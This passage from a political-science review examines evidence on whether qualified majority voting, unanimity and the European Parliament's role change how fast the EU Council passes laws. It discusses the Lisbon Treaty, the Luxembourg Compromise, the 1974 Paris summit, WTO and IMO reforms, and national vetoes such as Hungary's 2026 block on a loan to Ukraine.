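| Subject outside the main economic areas | 1.7 to 3.0 | not in the model |
| Enlargements of 1981 and 1986 | not in the model | no significant effect |
| One more proposal in the backlog | not in the model | 0.993 |

Before 1987, the Parliament only gave an opinion on laws, under a procedure called consultation. The Single European Act added the cooperation procedure, which gave the Parliament a second reading and made its amendments hard for the Council to overturn. In 1993, the Maastricht Treaty added co-decision, which let the Parliament reject a law outright.

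Schulz and König overstate the difference between the effects of the voting rule and the Parliament's role when they describe the voting rule as having by far the greatest effect. The confidence interval for the Parliament's role runs from about 2.8 to 5.3 and overlaps widely with the one for the voting rule.

The two effects usually occur together, because the Council normally decides by QMV under cooperation and co-decision. In Schulz and König's model, a proposal under majority voting with a formal role for the Parliament takes only about 20% less time than one under unanimity without that role (e^(1.351 − 1.574) = 0.80). In Golub's model, combining the 13% reduction from QMV with the delay from cooperation gives a waiting time more than twice as long as under unanimity with consultation. If the statistically insignificant terms for 1987–93 are included, the two effects almost cancel out.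 Golub concluded from such estimates that the reforms had made law-making slower on balance. The delay came from the governments adding another body whose agreement was necessary, not from majority voting.

Golub and Steunenberg found that the delay from the cooperation procedure outweighs the benefit of QMV during a proposal's first 8 months, that the two cancel out for the next 8, and that the benefit of QMV is larger after 16 months. The procedure's additional reading takes time even when everybody agrees, so it most affects proposals that would otherwise have passed quickly.

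Disagreement among governments is harder to measure, so Schulz and König infer it from each proposal's subject. They argue that all governments stood to gain from the internal market, while the benefits of common social or environmental policy were less clear. Proposals outside the internal market took about three times as long as those within it, but the subjects also differ in many other ways, including how technical the laws are.

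In *Divergence or convergence?*, König (2007) tried to measure governments' disagreement for 9,131 proposals made from 1984 to 1998. König estimated each government's position from its parties' election manifestos, then took the distance between the two most extreme governments in each policy area. In agriculture, trade and the internal market, proposals took longer when this distance was larger. The measure is crude, because a party's general remarks about human rights or regional autonomy count toward its position on the internal market. The model also assumes that disagreement has the same effect under every voting rule, so it does not test the gridlock interval's prediction that disagreement slows a council more under unanimity.

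König concludes that QMV greatly speeds up decisions and that the Parliament slows them only modestly. The coefficient for the voting rule (about 0.75) is roughly five times the one for the Parliament (about 0.15) in absolute value. But the article is inconsistent about what its coefficients mean. In one sentence of the results, König writes that QMV *increases* duration, and the variable for the Parliament equals 1 when the Parliament is absent. The coefficients therefore can't be safely converted into waiting times, and the article adds little to the evidence on the size of the effect.

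Enlargement has had much less effect on the speed of EU lawmaking than most theories predict. Adding members should make unanimity harder to reach, and it reduces the share of possible coalitions large enough to win a qualified majority. Golub reports that this share fell from nearly 22% before 1973 to under 10% after 1986, yet lawmaking did not become measurably slower under either rule when Greece, Spain and Portugal joined. The 2007 study found that enlargement made lawmaking faster.

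Golub offers two explanations. New members must accept existing EU law before they join, so they may not add much disagreement. Governments also usually settle issues separately instead of trading across them, which may keep the number of realistic coalitions fairly constant. A third possibility is that the enlargement variables only mark dates, so the estimated effect of the Iberian accession would include anything else that made the Council faster after 1986.

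### After 2004

More recent data suggest that the voting rule may no longer matter. *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2022) applied a Cox model to 1,124 directives that the EU adopted from 1990 to 2019, and found that the voting rule had no effect on duration after 2004. The 1995 enlargement was the only one in the period that slowed law-making, even though ten countries joined in 2004. A greater role for the Parliament still slowed it, as did novelty and complexity.

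This null result warrants some caution because, like Sloot and Verschuren's, it is based only on adopted laws. A directive that one government has blocked for ten years, for example, is not in the data.

The number of unanimity cases is probably also small. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) compiles 1,154 legislative decisions that the Council made from 2010 to 2021, of which only 103 (9%) required unanimity. If the same share applied to the 288 directives in the dataset, about 26 would have required unanimity, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

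In the same dataset, the effect of the voting rule has become hard to separate from that of the Parliament's role. Of the 1,154 decisions, 1,049 went through the ordinary legislative procedure (formerly co-decision) and 105 through other procedures. These numbers are so close to the 1,051 majority and 103 unanimity decisions that the groups must largely overlap. Laws under QMV now almost always need the Parliament's agreement as well, while laws under unanimity usually follow a different procedure. A regression can separate the two effects only by using the few cases that break this pattern.

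Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi does not compare durations by voting rule. The average of 586 days from proposal to signature covers 968 proposals and leaves out laws that do not need the Parliament's signature, which probably removes most unanimity cases. It is in practice an average for QMV. Even so, the times vary widely:

| Laws signed, 2010–21 | Average days |
|---|---|
| Agreed at first reading | 502 |
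| Agreed at second reading | 1,055 |
| Regulations | 555 |
| Directives | 759 |
| Economy | 435 |
| Justice and home affairs | 724 |

These averages are not directly comparable with Schulz and König's median of 156 days, so the fourfold difference does not prove that the EU has slowed down that much. A few very slow laws raise an average much more than a median, and their earlier sample consisted mostly of farm and trade measures in which the Parliament had no formal role.

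Bressanelli and colleagues help explain why some laws take much longer than others under the same voting rule. They followed 2,139 co-decision proposals month by month from 1999 to 2024, including those still pending, and recorded whether the European Council mentioned each one in its summit conclusions. The European Council consists of the member states' heads of state or government. It cannot pass laws, but it mentioned 305 of the proposals and often called for quick agreement on them.

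A mention by the leaders raised a proposal's chance of adoption early in its life, but the effect weakened after about a year and a half and was gone by about 30 months. It was mostly limited to the period after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, when a mention was associated with a 49% higher chance of adoption in any given month. In that period, laws that responded to a crisis had almost twice the usual chance, whether or not the leaders had mentioned them. Two packages of rules on economic governance during the eurozone crisis passed in 405 and 545 days, compared with an average of 639.

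Leaders may mention proposals that are already close to agreement, which would make their influence look larger than it is. They may also return to old proposals because these are stuck, which could explain why the effect disappears. In either case, political urgency produces large differences in speed while the voting rule stays the same. A comparison of voting rules that ignores urgency could easily confuse its effect with that of the voting rule.

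### Why the effect might have faded

One explanation is that governments have gone back to seeking everyone's agreement even where they could vote. Golub suspected this in 1999, after finding that decisions under QMV took 91% longer following the Maastricht Treaty, and called it an emerging "veto culture". But the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and Golub and Steunenberg later judged the habit of unanimity to be weaker than Golub had thought. The evidence that this happened in the 1990s is therefore thin, but it could still have happened in the larger Council after the 2004 enlargement.

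The Parliament may also have become the main source of delay. Most duration studies include the time the Council and the Parliament spend negotiating. If these talks take a year, the total changes little whether the ministers needed two months or four to agree among themselves. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that a 2007 agreement between the two institutions on how to conduct such talks sped up law-making more than most treaty reforms did. This is consistent with much of the delay now arising between the institutions rather than within the Council.

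A change in what the Commission proposes could have the same result. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi notes that the Commission often holds back proposals that are likely to fail, so the unanimity proposals it still makes may be easy ones that pass about as fast as those under QMV. The veto would then be as powerful as before, but it would deter proposals before they are made, so measures of how long laws take wouldn't include this effect.

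The Parliament's influence and the choice of proposals seem more likely than a general return to unanimity to explain most of the change, because they follow from how the EU now makes laws and do not depend on the weak evidence for a veto culture. Under either explanation, majority voting could still make agreement within the Council easier without visibly affecting the total time. Testing this would require data on proposals that never passed and on how long ministers alone need to agree. Researchers can also study what happened when a rule or convention changed, as *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) does for the Paris summit of 1974.

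## What happened when the EU's voting rules and conventions changed

Most duration studies pool proposals from many years and policy areas in one regression, so much of the estimated effect of QMV comes from comparing, say, farm laws under QMV with tax laws under unanimity. The control variables then have to account for every other difference between the two areas.

A treaty reform allows a closer comparison. If police laws move from unanimity to QMV, a researcher can compare police laws from before and after the change, so any lasting difficulty with police laws affects both groups. Other conditions may have changed over the same years, so the researcher also follows laws whose voting rule stayed the same. Suppose the median time for police laws falls from 600 days to 450, while the median for the unaffected laws falls from 400 to 350. The unaffected laws suggest that police laws would have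 become about 50 days faster anyway, so the researcher would attribute the other 100 days to the new rule.

This reasoning holds only if both groups would have changed by about the same amount without the reform, and if the reform changed nothing else for police laws. The Lisbon Treaty did change other things for police laws.

### The Lisbon Treaty

The Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009. In a paper for a 2012 conference in Taipei, Häge compared legislative proposals made before and after that date, using 1,038 proposals from 2005 to 2011. To make the two periods comparable, Häge matched each treaty article with its successor in the new treaty and left out acts that were not legislation. The study begins in 2005 because the previous rule change took effect then. Häge treated proposals still pending when the Lisbon Treaty took effect as censored from that day.

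The voting rule changed for 90 of the proposals. The other 948 form two comparison groups:

| Voting rule | Proposals before | Proposals after | Median days before | Median days after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, then QMV | 59 | 31 | 580 | 596 | 0.79 |
| Unanimity throughout | 91 | 16 | 362 | 330 | 0.95 |
| QMV throughout | 595 | 246 | 433 | 449 | 0.09 |

The median rose by 16 days both for the proposals that moved to QMV and for those under QMV throughout. The p-value of 0.79 means that a difference at least this large would appear about four times in five if the treaty had no effect on speed. Taken alone, these figures suggest that QMV made no difference.

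However, 71 of the 90 proposals concern justice and home affairs, mainly police cooperation and criminal justice. For most of them, the treaty replaced consultation with co-decision at the same moment as it replaced unanimity with QMV. The Parliament could therefore block these laws for the first time. Häge used the same 1,038 proposals to examine the effect of that change:

| Parliament's role | Proposals before | Proposals after | Median days before | Median days after | p-value |
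|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, then co-decision | 200 | 75 | 251 | 581 | below 0.01 |
| Consultation throughout | 85 | 17 | 389 | 370 | 0.74 |
| Co-decision throughout | 460 | 201 | 439 | 444 | 0.53 |

Where the Parliament gained co-decision, the median time to the Council's first decision more than doubled, while it barely changed in the comparison groups. The extra readings that co-decision adds come after that first decision, so they cannot explain the increase.

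The two reforms may therefore have cancelled each other out. Co-decision was associated with a 2.3-fold increase in decision time (581 / 251). If it slowed the 90 proposals by the same factor, their median under unanimity would have risen from 580 days to about 1,340. QMV would then have had to cut that by 56% to produce the actual median of 596 days, which is well within the 13% to 79% range from the earlier regressions.

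But the 2.3-fold increase may not apply to police laws, because it comes mostly from agriculture and fisheries laws. QMV applied to those laws before and after the treaty, so the voting rule cannot have caused the change. They took a median of 223 days under consultation, while under co-decision an estimated 54% were still pending after 544 days. Police laws were already slow under consultation, so the Parliament may have added less delay to them. In that case, a much smaller effect of QMV would have been enough to offset that delay.

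Only a few proposals can separate the two effects. Ten were in areas where co-decision already applied and only the voting rule changed. The six after the treaty, under QMV, passed faster than the four before it. Another ten were in justice and home affairs, which was under QMV throughout and gained co-decision, and proposals there took slightly longer after the change. Both results fit the two effects cancelling out, but Häge considers the numbers far too small for a reliable conclusion.

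Even without this problem, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. By the standard formula for comparing two such groups, an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the hazard rate requires about 190 adopted proposals, split evenly between the groups. Häge had 90 proposals, and not all of them were adopted. The data also end in mid-January 2012, so only proposals from the treaty's first six months could have been pending for as long as 596 days. The estimate for the period after Lisbon depends heavily on those early proposals.

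Häge ran a pooled Cox regression on the same 1,038 proposals and found a large, statistically significant advantage for QMV. That estimate depends on the assumption that QMV has the same effect in every policy area and under every procedure, because some combinations of voting rule and parliamentary role hardly exist in the data. This casts doubt on other pooled estimates for the years after 1987, when QMV and a stronger Parliament were usually introduced together. Schulz and König's estimate is less affected, because the Parliament rarely had a formal role in the proposals they studied.

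### The Luxembourg Compromise

Governments can also agree to apply the voting rules differently without rewriting them, and such a change in convention can provide another test. The best-known convention in the EU's history dates from 1966.

The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, scheduled several policy fields to move from unanimity to QMV on 1 January 1966. In June 1965, French president Charles de Gaulle ordered his officials to boycott the Council. The dispute was officially about funding the common farm policy, but de Gaulle's main objection was arguably to the coming majority votes. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise.

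The Compromise concerned decisions that the treaty allowed by majority vote but that affected a member's "very important interests". The six governments said they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The governments recorded that they disagreed about what should happen if they could not reach agreement.

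The treaty's voting rules stayed the same, but most historians and political scientists think the Compromise kept ministers from using majority voting. On their account, ministers kept negotiating until nobody objected, even when no important interest was at stake. *Not dead yet* (Reestman and Beukers, 2017) takes this view and dates the end of the practice to the Single European Act of 1987.

Reestman and Beukers also explain how a government could have a veto that the treaty did not give it. Several governments, including those of France and Britain, were willing to vote with any member that invoked a vital interest, even if they had no objection to the proposal. Together they usually had enough votes to block it. This informal veto depended on the other governments accepting that a vital interest was at stake. In 2014, British prime minister David Cameron explored using it to stop Jean-Claude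 Juncker from becoming president of the Commission. French president François Hollande replied that no vital interest was involved, and the attempt failed.

Reestman and Beukers think such a veto survives because the EU has little power to make an unwilling government act. In September 2015, the Council outvoted Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania to adopt a mandatory scheme for relocating refugees. Hardly any member state carried it out, though practical failures were also part of the reason. This is the compliance problem in Maggi and Morelli's model. It would not show up in a study of how long decisions take, because the scheme would still count as a decision.

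The evidence conflicts on how often the Council voted in the years after the Compromise. Golub and Ovádek report that Jean De Ruyt, a former Belgian ambassador, counted between six and ten majority decisions from 1966 to 1974 and around 35 from 1974 to 1979. Yet Commission reports described majority voting as standard practice by 1977. Vote counts could not settle the question anyway, because they miss cases in which a minority gives way under threat of a vote.

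### The 1974 Paris summit

In December 1974, the heads of government met in Paris and declared that they should renounce the practice of requiring unanimous consent for every decision. They did not amend the treaty. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told Parliament a few days later that the Luxembourg Compromise had not changed.

Golub and Ovádek used the summit to test the standard account. If the Compromise had disabled QMV and the summit revived it, proposals under QMV should have been no faster than those under unanimity before the summit, but faster afterwards. If the veto survived the summit, proposals under QMV should have been no faster in either period.

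The study began with 2,606 Commission proposals from 1973 to 1976 and kept the 1,616 that rested only on treaty articles, to exclude routine measures. Of these, 785 came before the summit and 831 after it. The study followed each proposal until 1981, a period without enlargements or major treaty reforms. The treaty placed about 70% of the proposals under QMV, but only about 20% of the directives.

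QMV sped up adoption in both periods. In the model that combines all types of law, the effect depends on a proposal's age. Before the summit, the hazard rate under QMV, as a multiple of the rate under unanimity, was

e^(−0.343 + 0.196 × ln *t*)

where *t* is the number of days since the proposal. After 21 days, ln *t* is 3.04, so the exponent is −0.343 + 0.597 = 0.254 and the multiple is 1.29. QMV therefore raised the hazard rate by 29%. After the summit, the exponent is lower by 0.154:

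| Days since proposal | Advantage of QMV before the summit | Advantage of QMV after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 29% | 10% |
| 90 | 71% | 47% |
| 360 | 125% | 93% |

The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 36% fall in the multiple to a 14% rise, so the summit is unlikely to have strengthened QMV by much.

QMV's advantage grows with a proposal's age, whereas earlier studies found that QMV helped most in the first months. The growth may come from combining different types of law in one model. In separate models for directives, regulations and decisions, the effect of QMV does not change with age. Directives took the longest, so they made up a growing share of the proposals still pending. They also gained the most from QMV, so a combined model could show a growing effect even if the effect on each type of law stayed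 constant.

Golub and Ovádek also give percentages for each type of law. Their figures for the period after the summit appear to use the wrong baseline. For directives, they report that QMV raised the hazard rate by 400% before the summit and 230% after it. The second figure follows from their coefficients only if one adds the general change in speed after the summit (1.62 + 0.438 − 0.853 = 1.205, and e^1.205 = 3.34). That compares QMV after the summit with unanimity *before* it. Without the 0.438, the comparison is between the two rules in the same period:

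| Type of law | Before the summit | After the summit, as published | After the summit, same-period baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | 400% | 230% | 115% |
| Regulations | 43% | 25% | 36% |
| Decisions | 58% | not given | 33% |

With the correction, the advantage of QMV is still smaller after the summit for every type of law, which doesn't support the idea that the summit revived majority voting. The correction also weakens the claim that QMV worked equally well in both periods, at least for directives. However, the fall from 400% to 115% is significant only at the 10% level, and only about 40 directives came under QMV, so the true change could be anything from a collapse to no change.

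### Did majority voting work in the 1970s?

Golub and Ovádek conclude that the summit had no effect because QMV had been working all along. Their design supports the finding about the summit better than it supports this explanation. They compare the gap in speed between QMV and unanimity proposals before and after December 1974, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between the two groups. But the gap within each period still compares proposals on different subjects, and the main models do not control for policy area. If the QMV subjects were easier to agree on, their proposals would have passed faster in both periods even if every member state had a veto.

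Other evidence favors Golub and Ovádek's explanation. Shortly before the summit, the Commission listed the QMV proposals that governments were improperly blocking and found only five, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Compromise left hundreds of proposals to die. But governments and the Commission widely believed at the time that members were abusing the veto, and Golub and Ovádek cannot fully explain why that belief was so common if QMV was working.

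Their study of 28 proposals on farm tariffs shows that the Council could restore a veto without breaking any voting rule, by changing a proposal's legal basis. The Commission could base each proposal on Article 43 of the treaty, which allowed qualified majority voting, or on Article 28, which almost always required unanimity. Before the summit, the Commission chose Article 43 for 11 of 13 proposals, and the Council changed ten of those to Article 28. After the summit, the Commission chose Article 43 for 10 of 15, and the Council changed nine of those.

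One of these proposals, from April 1975, would have suspended or lowered duties on a long list of products. Ireland alone opposed the cuts on several kinds of fish. Klaus Meyer, a senior Commission official, wrote in May that the prospect of a vote had pushed Ireland toward a compromise. In June, the Council adopted the law under Article 28, with duties of 15% on mackerel instead of the proposed 12%, and 12% on herring instead of 8%. The threat of a vote may have hurried Ireland, but Ireland still obtained concessions, and the final decision formally required its consent.

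Golub and Ovádek classify proposals by the legal basis the Commission chose, so their QMV group includes laws that the Council adopted under unanimity. If unanimity is slower, this makes QMV's speed advantage look smaller than it was.

### What a cleaner test would need

Häge's study of Lisbon found no gain in speed from QMV, and Golub and Ovádek's study of Paris found a large one, but the two studies examine different changes. The Lisbon Treaty changed the formal rule and the Parliament's powers, while the Paris summit changed only what governments said about using the rule.

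In the 1970s the Parliament could not block laws, so data from that period, unlike almost all later data, don't mix the effect of QMV with delay from a parliamentary veto. Consultation did slow laws down, but Golub and Ovádek control for it. In their combined model, it lowered the hazard rate by about 80% after 21 days, and the effect disappeared after about eight months. Häge's data include laws whose voting rule changed, which the 1970s data lack, but they come from a period when co-decision was common.

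A clean test would compare a subject that moved from unanimity to qualified majority voting (QMV), while the Parliament's role stayed the same, with similar laws in the same policy area that kept their old rule. Häge had ten proposals on subjects that moved this way, and few laws in justice and home affairs that stayed under unanimity. Detecting a 50% increase in the hazard rate would require roughly twenty times as many proposals.

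Häge's *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* traces the Council's internal documents for every legislative proposal from 2004 to 2025. This dataset could show when a minority was blocking a proposal, which formal votes do not reveal because the Council votes only when it is sure that a proposal will pass. It would also help by giving researchers many more years of laws from after the Lisbon Treaty. But more years cannot separate the effects of QMV from those of co-decision in fields where both began at the same time.

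The timing of a reform also makes its effect hard to isolate. If states choose rules to suit their circumstances, as Maggi and Morelli expect, a reform may coincide with other changes that speed up decisions. Because governments know in advance that a reform is coming, they may delay a difficult proposal until the rule changes, or use a veto while they still have it. There is an example of such a veto in world trade.

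### Rule changes outside the EU

Few researchers have compared individual decisions before and after a rule change outside the EU. They could use the shift toward consensus since 1990 that Gould describes to test whether such a shift slows decisions. The two best-documented cases were shifts away from consensus.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, settled trade disputes by consensus, so a government could veto a ruling against it. Since 1995, the WTO has adopted every ruling unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) compares disputes under the two systems.

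Governments left 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings (1990 to 1995) unadopted, including six of the last nine. The vetoes stopped once the WTO began work, partly by definition, because a losing government could no longer block anything alone. Those last years also make GATT look worse than it usually was. In the 1980s, it resolved more than 80% of disputes successfully despite the veto, because governments felt strong pressure to accept rulings. Hudec thinks governments used the veto so freely in the last years because they had already agreed to abolish it and had little to lose. Comparing the WTO with only those years would therefore overstate the effect of the reform.

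The number of disputes also rose sharply after the veto ended, but other changes account for almost all of the increase. Governments challenged 98 trade measures in the WTO's first 3.3 years, compared with the 52 expected at the 1990–93 pace. The WTO's founding agreements had created many new obligations, such as those on patents and services, and bound developing countries more tightly. Hudec traces 20 of the 46 extra cases to the new obligations and about 25 to the larger share of complaints against developing countries, with little overlap. As with the Lisbon Treaty, governments had changed the decision rule and other important conditions at the same time.

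The share of disputes that reached a panel, the group of experts that rules on a case, did not rise either. It was about 53% under GATT in the 1980s and about 45% under the WTO. Hudec suggests that some governments may now remove an illegal measure early because they can no longer block the ruling. A count of rulings would miss this effect of the new rule. Governments may also file more complaints just to gain leverage. Nobody had yet studied the settled cases closely enough to tell.

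The change was clearer when the International Maritime Organization (IMO) stopped requiring two thirds of its members to ratify amendments. Members adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1974 convention treats most technical amendments as accepted after a set period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments whose ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

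This case has no comparison group, and the account comes from the organization itself. Still, a change from none of six amendments to nearly routine adoption is too large to attribute easily to a general shift in shipping politics. The reform also hardly lowered the share of states that must be willing to go along, because slightly more than a third could stop an amendment under either procedure. But they now have to object before the deadline, whereas under the old procedure they could stop an amendment by ignoring it.

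## Votes and vetoes on record in the EU

Governments in the EU Council seldom outvote one another, even when the rules allow it. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?*, more than 80% of Council decisions from 2010 to 2024 passed with no government voting against. The share fell below 75% in 2023 and 2024.

### Agreement where a majority is enough

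These percentages come from the EU Council Monitor, a database of 1,635 public votes from 2010 to July 2025. In *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues count a vote as consensual if no government voted against it, even if some abstained. This definition is generous, because an abstention counts as a no under QMV.

The records also mix laws passed under unanimity with laws passed under QMV, and every law passed under unanimity is consensual by this definition. In Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's data, 9% of the Council's legislative decisions required unanimity. If the same share applies here, an overall consensus rate of 80% means about 78% under QMV ((80 − 9) / 91), so the mixing makes little difference.

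The Council's voting records have important gaps. The Council has to publish its votes on legislation, but it keeps most others private, including those on sanctions. The published votes are also taken on the final compromise, after governments have done most of their bargaining.

Environmental policy, which rarely requires unanimity, is the main exception to the pattern of consensus. Only 30% of environmental decisions in 2023 and 50% in 2024 passed by consensus. Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria voted no or abstained most often. These percentages may rest on only a handful of votes, because the database averages fewer than five per policy area per year. But EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) reports that unanimous votes have become less common across the Council, apart from a temporary recovery during the Covid pandemic and the early phase of the war in Ukraine.

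### Custom or the shadow of the vote

The Centre for European Reform concludes that the Council behaves as if unanimity still applied where it does not. If so, extending qualified majority voting to new subjects would change little. The other explanation is that the possibility of being outvoted affects how governments negotiate before a vote. Pirozzi, in *Shadows of Unanimity*, expects majority voting in foreign policy to have this effect, giving governments at risk of being in the minority a reason to negotiate harder and build alliances.

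A high rate of consensus fits both explanations. Proposals that only one or two governments oppose would be a better test. If custom gives every government a veto, these proposals should stall about as often under QMV as under unanimity. If governments compromise because they could be outvoted (the shadow of the vote), these proposals should usually pass under QMV, and only those with enough opponents to form a blocking minority should stall. The content of the laws would also help distinguish the explanations, because a lone opponent with a customary veto should win larger concessions than one that the others could outvote. Both tests require data on what governments wanted when negotiations began, which votes on the final text do not provide.

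The evidence so far favors the shadow of the vote as at least part of the explanation. Governments voted against one another in nearly a fifth of the recorded decisions and in most of the environmental ones in 2023, so custom cannot give every government a veto over everything. EU laws proposed before 2000 also passed faster under QMV than under unanimity, which is hard to explain if governments ignored the voting rule. Custom might still protect a government on the few matters it cares about most. Some of the recorded no votes may be symbolic, cast by governments that had already won concessions and wanted to show voters at home that they had resisted.

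### Proposals that never reach a vote

Häge warns that voting data exaggerate how consensual the Council is, because it votes only when it is sure a proposal will pass. Suppose the Commission makes 100 proposals. Nobody opposes 60 of them, one or two governments oppose 15, and a blocking minority opposes 25. The Council votes on the 75 that can pass and leaves the other 25 pending. The records then show consensus in 60 of 75 votes, or 80%, although a quarter of the proposals are stuck.

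A proposal can fail under qualified majority voting (QMV) without a recorded vote, as in the EU's dispute over its trade with Israel. Several governments wanted to suspend the EU's association agreement with Israel over human rights violations in Gaza, but this required unanimity, and Germany, Italy, Hungary, Austria and the Czech Republic were among those opposed. In September 2025, the Commission proposed suspending only the trade part, which needed just a qualified majority. The Council had still not approved the proposal when Pirozzi wrote in July 2026.

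Pirozzi takes this as evidence that governments sometimes use unanimity as an excuse for a lack of political will. The five governments named represent more than 35% of the EU's population, so if all of them opposed the narrower proposal too, they could block it under QMV. Majority voting helps when a few governments object, but much less when those governments represent large populations.

### Forty-eight vetoes

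The closest thing to a voting record for decisions that require unanimity is a list of vetoes kept by Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London. Ovádek says in *euverse*, a collection of online dashboards, that the list covers every member state's veto on a Council file since 2010 and was compiled by hand from the public record. In an article on Hungary, Ovádek (2025) counts the EU statements and decisions that the country "has been reported as blocking". A veto in this sense therefore means that a country was reported to have blocked a statement or decision, not that it voted against a proposal.

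By spring 2026, the list contained 48 vetoes. *The unanimity trap*, by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, attributes 21 to Hungary, seven to Poland, and two each to Greece, the Netherlands and Austria. Vetoes have become more frequent. Of the 45 that the Centre for European Reform counted between 2011 and 2025, a third fell in the most recent year and a half, a rate of about ten a year, compared with two or three a year before. Part of the increase could reflect closer press attention since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because a hand-compiled list depends on what becomes public.

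Nobody has published how often EU governments could have used a veto, so the count of vetoes can't be turned into a rate. Ten vetoes in 100 decisions is the same rate as three in 30, so a rise in vetoes may only reflect a rise in decisions. The number of opportunities must be large. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, counts more than 150 in a single country's negotiations to join the EU. With six countries negotiating, that makes more than 900 over the course of their talks, and enlargement is only one of the subjects that require unanimity.

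The totals also don't show how many of the blocked decisions passed later, or after what delay. They count blocked non-binding statements as well as blocked decisions on money and sanctions. Greece held up North Macedonia's path to membership for almost 15 years, while other vetoes lasted only weeks. A study of decisiveness would need start and end dates for each veto, and would have to treat vetoes still in force as censored.

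The list also omits veto threats, so a government whose threats always worked would never appear on it. Ovádek thinks that actual vetoes are only a small part of the problem, because the EU often accommodates or compensates a government that threatens one, for example by releasing money withheld over rule-of-law violations.

Hardly any of the listed vetoes appear in the voting records, because the Council of the EU does not hold a vote when it knows that a government will refuse. When someone requested documents about the vetoes on aid to Ukraine, the Council (2026) replied that no member had cast a veto in a formal vote.

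### The €90 billion loan to Ukraine

Hungary's block on a loan to Ukraine in early 2026 is well enough documented to follow by date:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | EU leaders agree to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, with an opt-out for Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia |
| Late January 2026 | A drone attack damages the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia |
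| 11 February | The European Parliament adopts the three laws needed for the loan |
| 20 February | Hungary blocks one of the three laws in COREPER, the ambassadors' committee |
| 24 February | The Council adopts the other two |
| April | Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, loses the parliamentary election |
| 22 April | Hungary lifts its veto |
| 23 April | The Council adopts the third law |

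The opt-out was meant to prevent a veto by exempting the three governments from helping to pay the interest on the loan. In *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, Gros (2025) valued this exemption at about €80 million a year for all three together. Hungary vetoed the loan two months after Gros concluded that it had given up its veto over support for Ukraine.

Only one of the three laws, an amendment to the EU's long-term budget, required unanimity.

 

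The amendment made the budget a guarantee for the loan, so Ukraine could not receive the money without it (European Parliamentary Research Service, *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, 2026). Hungary said it would block the amendment until Ukraine restored oil deliveries (Ukrainska Pravda, *Revealed*, 2026). Ukraine answered that repairs were under way but Russian bombardment was complicating them. António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote to Orbán that a consensus binds leaders once they reach it (Liboreiro, *EU accuses Hungary of disloyalty for vetoing €90 billion loan to Ukraine*, 2026).

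The three laws allow an unusually close comparison of voting rules because they served the same purpose and the Parliament adopted them on the same day. The Council passed the two that did not need Hungary's vote within 13 days of the Parliament's vote, but took 71 days to pass the third, which required unanimity. This is a single case, and it is well known because of the veto, so we cannot infer the usual effect of unanimity from it. But it shows how a veto over one necessary part can delay a whole package, even when governments could pass the rest without the objector.

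The EU had planned the first payment for early April, but Ukrainska Pravda's *EU approves €90bn loan for Ukraine and adopts 20th sanctions package* (2026) gives the new date as the end of May or early June, a delay of about two months.

The reason the veto ended is less clear. Pirozzi emphasizes Orbán's defeat by Péter Magyar, while Ukrainska Pravda reports that Hungary and Slovakia signed only after Russian oil had arrived through the pipeline. Orbán's government lifted the veto before the new one took office, since he was still the outgoing prime minister in early May, when Human Rights Watch published *Hungary's Orban is gone, now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026). His government had obtained what it demanded and had also lost the election that some ministers thought explained the veto's timing, and either could have been enough to end the veto.

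Hungary had also blocked the EU's twentieth package of sanctions against Russia, which passed on the same day as the loan. It had won more by resisting earlier packages. Pirozzi lists an exemption for pipeline oil, longer deadlines for ending seaborne imports, EU support for Hungarian energy projects and temporary opt-outs. These concessions changed what the sanctions did, but they would not show up in a count of decisions or a measure of duration.

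The Council finished the loan package about four months after the leaders' agreement, well below the 586-day average for EU laws signed between 2010 and 2021. This speed probably reflects the urgency of the war rather than the unanimity rule, and the loan would have passed even faster without the veto.

### Ways round a veto

Governments have found several ways to act despite an objection. The mildest is constructive abstention, which the EU treaty allows in foreign policy. A government that uses it does not have to apply the decision but accepts that it binds the EU. The Centre for European Reform lists four uses, the first on a mission to Kosovo in 2008. In October 2022, Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on supplying lethal weapons to Ukraine, and Hungary abstained on a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Hungary abstained again in May 2024, on a fund for military aid. In December 2023,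 Orbán did much the same informally by leaving the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine.

When Hungary refused to endorse statements of support for Ukraine in March 2025, the other 26 governments published them anyway. They did the same with a text on enlargement that December. According to European Western Balkans (2025), that text also set up a working party to draft Montenegro's accession treaty, so it was more than a declaration. But 26 governments cannot impose EU sanctions or amend the budget in this way, because the treaties require all 27 to agree.

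A third option is to choose a different legal basis. The EU's freeze on Russian state assets used to lapse every six months unless all governments agreed to renew it. In December 2025, the EU made the freeze indefinite under Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies. The freeze now continues if governments fail to agree. Article 122 requires only a qualified majority, so Hungary could not have stopped the change alone, although Gros attributes the change to Hungary and its allies choosing not to object.

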